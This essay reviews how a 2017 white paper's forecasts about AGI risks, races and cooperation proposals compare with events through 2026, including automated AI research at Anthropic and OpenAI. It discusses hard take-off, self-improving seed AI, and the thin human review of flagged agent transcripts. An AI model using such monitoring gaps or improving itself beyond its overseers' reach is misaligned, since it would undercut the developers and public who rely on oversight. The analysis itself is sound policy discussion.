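| Corporate power | Companies gain power through AI | Personalised propaganda entrenches a few multinationals |
| Faster science | AI speeds up research | A small laboratory makes something catastrophic |
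| Surveillance and false evidence | Fake recordings become easier to make | People can no longer establish what is true |
| Unrest | Large shifts in wealth, status and power | Serious conflict with those who lose out |

**Autonomous weapons** have spread much as expected. Cheap drones became central to the war in Ukraine, and both sides have fitted some with software that can follow a target after the operator loses contact. States have been the main users so far, though the white paper's most vivid example was of a terrorist using such weapons.

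Duettmann also noted that about 90 countries were expected at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which began in November 2017. The UN secretary-general later called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the negotiators were due to report to a review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

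**Corporate power** worried Duettmann, who feared that companies would use personal data to influence people and pointed to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election. In several experiments, people have shifted their political views after talking to a chatbot, so the white paper's "super-propaganda tools" seem plausible. But people in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, which voters don't have to do.

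Duettmann expected AI to strengthen companies relative to governments, but noted that a very large company cannot avoid a government order by simply closing down, as the small email provider Lavabit had done. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon better illustrates this limit on large companies than their growing power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company was powerful enough to contest the government's terms, but the government refused any restrictions and punished it by designating it a supply-chain risk.

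**Faster science** has arrived, most visibly in mathematics. Duettmann was more concerned with biology and materials, and cited an algorithm that took under 42 hours to work out how flatworms regenerate. In 2022 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. Working out one structure in the laboratory can take months or years. Biologists still choose the questions and check the predictions that matter to them, so this is the kind of joint human and machine discovery that Duettmann considered normal in 2017.

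Laboratory tests take much longer than predictions. They also slow down anyone trying to build a weapon, which may be one reason the catastrophe that Duettmann thought possible in theory has not happened. This is only weakly reassuring, since one successful attempt would be enough to cause it.

**Fabricated evidence** was the most timely of the five concerns. The word "deepfake" came into use within weeks of the white paper's publication, after a Reddit user of that name began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. By early 2024 criminals could stage a video call with imitations of a company's executives, and one such call led a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. People can still establish what happened in most such cases, but often only after the harm is done.

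Duettmann's preferred remedy was the "oracle", a system that settles what is true by consensus and gives people a financial reason to report honestly. Blockchain-based prediction markets, where people bet on events, would depend on oracles. These markets became popular, especially Polymarket, but their oracles have proved open to manipulation. In March 2025, a Polymarket question about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved as "yes" before any deal existed, after one participant cast about a quarter of the votes. The financial incentive to be honest works only if no one can profit more by controlling the oracle's decision. Prediction markets also do little to help someone on a video call decide whether the caller is real.

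**Unrest from inequality** is still mostly a forecast. In August 2025 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The effect on total employment was still small in October 2026. Duettmann expected the large shifts in wealth both on the path to AGI and when it arrives, so the forecast has not yet failed.

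The proposed remedies included a universal basic income and an "Inheritance Day" to share out unowned resources. More basic income trials have followed. In a German experiment whose results were published in April 2025, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as many hours as a comparison group. This is evidence against the fear that recipients would stop working, but a three-year trial funded by donations cannot show the effects of a permanent, tax-funded payment. No large country has introduced such a payment.

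## Did the report favour faster, slower or shared development of AGI, and what followed?

The white paper did not favour faster, slower or shared development. Participants' advice on when to build AGI ranged from "never" to "as soon as possible", and Duettmann left the choice to further research. But Duettmann recommended safety work that would be useful on any timeline, with extra effort on the work that would matter most if AGI came early, because there would be the least time to do it.

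### Reasons to hurry

One argument for faster development was that an AGI built sooner would run on weaker computers and so would probably improve itself more slowly. The later researchers work out how to build AGI, the more powerful their computers will be, and the more likely a hard take-off becomes. In a hard take-off, an AGI improves itself into a superintelligence within weeks, days or even hours, which leaves people almost no time to correct its goals.

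Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made much the same argument in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. The argument depends on hardware improving at the same pace whatever happens in AI research. But progress in AI has attracted the money for enormous data centres, including OpenAI's Stargate project, which it announced in January 2025 with a planned cost of $500 billion. The argument is much weaker if faster AI research also brings powerful hardware sooner, as this investment suggests.

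The other argument was about state risk, which accumulates for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. Duettmann thought the world was already in such a situation, because anyone who built an AGI could deploy it and cause a catastrophe. A careful developer might end that period by deploying a minimal system, just capable enough to prevent a hostile takeover, and refining it afterwards. Deployment would carry a one-time transition risk. MIRI published a similar plan that December and later clarified that "minimal" described the system's abilities, not the effort its builders should put into safety.

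Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state risk is 1% a year and the transition risk is 10%. Over 20 years of waiting, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so deploying at once looks safer. But the state risk takes more than ten years to reach 10%, so waiting is safer if the danger is expected to pass before then. Waiting also gives researchers time to make deployment safer. If five years of work cut the transition risk to 4%, the total risk would be about 9%, slightly lower than the 10% risk of deploying immediately.

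Rushing to build AGI might also provoke the leader's rivals. Duettmann warned that they could threaten the leader, possibly with nuclear weapons. In the example, a 9% chance that rushing caused a catastrophic war would cancel its advantage over waiting 20 years. Nobody has good estimates of any of these risks, so the calculation can't settle the dispute.

### Drexler's case for delay

Eric Drexler argued that people could get nearly everything they want from AGI without building it. AI research consists of many separate tasks that developers can automate one at a time, and better tools speed up the development of still better ones. Eventually, such AI services could do whatever people might ask of a superintelligence, without any single agent that can do everything. AGI would arrive relatively late, in a world that already had powerful AI tools for managing it.

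Duettmann objected that whoever is closest to AGI decides whether to build it, and they may regard narrow AI as permanently second best. This objection has held up well. Companies found that a single general-purpose model could translate, write code and answer legal questions, which made it a cheaper way to provide these services than assembling thousands of specialised ones.

### Which picture fits AI research in 2026?

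The workshop also described a seed AGI, which would rewrite its own code without human help. AI companies now publish enough about their work that it can be compared with this idea.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track AI's part in AI research. The headline figure was that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), "leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share had been under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal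 records and had Claude rate them, so the figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

Human supervision of AI agents can be limited. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week and sends only the 50 or so most urgent to a person.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system. The intern is not very reliable, judging by the figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours,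 up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. One would expect such unevenness if companies were automating research task by task, as Drexler predicted.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It estimates that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced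 the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure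 at about twelve, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

| Feature | Seed AGI | AI services | AI research in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | One primitive program | Many tools for separate tasks | A few capable general-purpose models |
| Source of improvement | The program rewrites its own code | Developers automate research step by step | Models do a growing share of the work on their successors |
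| Human role | None | People can direct the process | People set goals and supervise |
| Pace | Possibly a hard take-off | Gradual at first, potentially rapid | Perhaps doubled at one company |

Drexler's picture fits the process better, while the seed AGI picture fits only in that AI helps to build better AI. The same general-purpose model now does many of the tasks, which neither picture included. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI makes companies far more efficient while people keep control, or AI improves itself without people. Anthropic places itself on the second path, which is close to Drexler's picture.

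That path could still end in a rapid take-off, since Duettmann noted that AI services might improve very quickly without any self-improving agent. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's estimate strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could later slow progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but a hard take-off would need the acceleration to continue well beyond a doubling.

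### One leader or several?

Participants disagreed considerably about whether AGI would be safer in a unipolar world, where one developer is far ahead, or in a multipolar one, where several compete. The best argument for a single leader is that it can slow down to test its system without losing its place. In a close race, a developer that does so may fall behind, so even cautious developers have a reason to cut corners. The best argument for several competitors is that they can check one another's mistakes and ambitions. The history of totalitarian regimes is a reason not to trust a small elite with unchecked power.

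Both a multipolar world and a world with a single leader may be unstable. If a new technology briefly lets one competitor win a war, that competitor has a reason to attack before another gets the same chance. A multipolar world may therefore be safe in the long run only if defence keeps up with attack. A single leader has to hold off rivals that have strong reasons to threaten it. Duettmann added that if those rivals can make credible threats, the world is not really unipolar.

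Today's multipolar competition supports the worry about races. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate in slowing the development of the most advanced AI, which suggests that they find it hard to slow down alone. But automated research could let one company get far ahead of the others. If a company that is a year ahead doubles its pace and its rival doesn't, it will be two years ahead after twelve months, measured at the old pace. Theft might undo that lead, since Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

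### The five cooperation proposals

Duettmann briefly discussed five ways to get competitors to cooperate. Each has a rough counterpart today, although no evidence ties the later efforts to the white paper.

**Trading data** might get AI developers used to cooperating. Duettmann doubted that it would be enough, since free data on the internet might suffice to build AGI. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 mostly on text from the open web, which supports this doubt. A market in data did develop, but AI companies mostly pay publishers and websites such as Reddit, so it has done little to encourage cooperation among the companies themselves.

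**Graded AI levels** were meant to slow everyone down at a critical moment. Some researchers thought that much safety work would have to wait until they knew what kind of system they had, and would then take time. Regulators might label systems green, yellow or red. Under a red label, advanced hardware and self-improving AI would be banned. Duettmann objected that outsiders can monitor hardware fairly easily, but not software.

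The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also has tiers, but it sorts most systems by use rather than design. For general-purpose models it relies partly on hardware, presuming a "systemic risk" when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Company safety frameworks come closer to the 2017 idea. Anthropic's has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The objection about software still stands if experts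 with unusual access can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

**A global council** on AGI, which Altman and others had proposed, would give every affected party a voice. Duettmann feared that its resolutions, like the UN's, would have little force. Governments have since held AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris one in 2025. That August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Both are advisory, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Neither the summits nor the UN initiatives can enforce decisions.

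**Smart contracts** are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Duettmann's example was a contract that would publish a country's secrets if the country broke an AI treaty, which would remove the incentive to cheat. Hackers or a programming error might wrongly trigger the penalty, a danger that Duettmann compared to the "doomsday device" of Cold War debates. The contract would also need a way to detect cheating in the first place.

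Later research has concentrated on that difficulty. Three workshop participants, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, helped write a 2020 report on how AI developers could make claims that others can verify. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. By mid-2026 Anthropic wanted a verifiable global mechanism for slowing or pausing advanced AI, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. No government has agreed to one. Inspectors working for a rival country would need much more independence than METR's evaluators, who worked at Anthropic's invitation and could publish only what the company allowed.

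**AI safety as a common good** was the most hopeful proposal. Duettmann thought people might cooperate more if they saw AI as a shared project, like the physics laboratory CERN, rather than a race. One obstacle is the "unilateralist's curse". When many groups can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If ten laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 65%.

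The phrase "CERN for AI" has become popular, but its meaning has shifted. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, invoked CERN when announcing a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. The fund's main purpose was to help Europe catch up with the United States and China. A laboratory shared within one bloc may be useful, but it makes that bloc a stronger competitor, which is nearly the opposite of what Duettmann intended.

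### China's openness and the talks with Washington

Duettmann described Chinese corporate research as "still relatively closed compared to the US" and suggested that researchers make openness a condition of accepting a job. Models are now more open in China than in the US. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. In 2023, OpenAI had declined to reveal even the size of GPT-4.

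A company can release a model's weights without having an open research culture, though. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, and a company may give its model away simply to win users from better-known rivals. Openness can also work against the white paper's other aims. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which makes any system of permitted levels harder to enforce.

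Official cooperation has been slower. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing two years later (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former US officials defended the new talks partly as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which serves US interests more than the common good. A first session took place in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

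Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). According to both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will "exchange views" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November. In the quoted passages, neither side accepted any limit on its AI development. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding during a cyberattack, and the 2017 participants would probably have welcomed it.

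### What governments did

Duettmann also made three general recommendations to governments. The first was to take near-term threats seriously, especially cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and unemployment caused by automation. Governments have done the most about cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, runs hacking tests. Governments have not yet agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, and their work on unemployment is still mostly research. Britain opened a unit to study AI and the future of work only in January 2026.

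Governments have largely ignored the advice to foster an open and cooperative culture focused on the common good. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, titled *Winning the Race*. One exception is a network of government AI safety institutes that began meeting in 2024, though China was not a founding member.

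Governments have loosely followed the third recommendation, which was to give AI safety organisations more money. Britain initially committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, a large sum by the standards of AI safety in 2017. It spent most of that money on building a government body, whereas the organisations at the workshop were mainly nonprofits and university centres. The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million from several funders, is closer to what Duettmann recommended because it makes grants to outside researchers.
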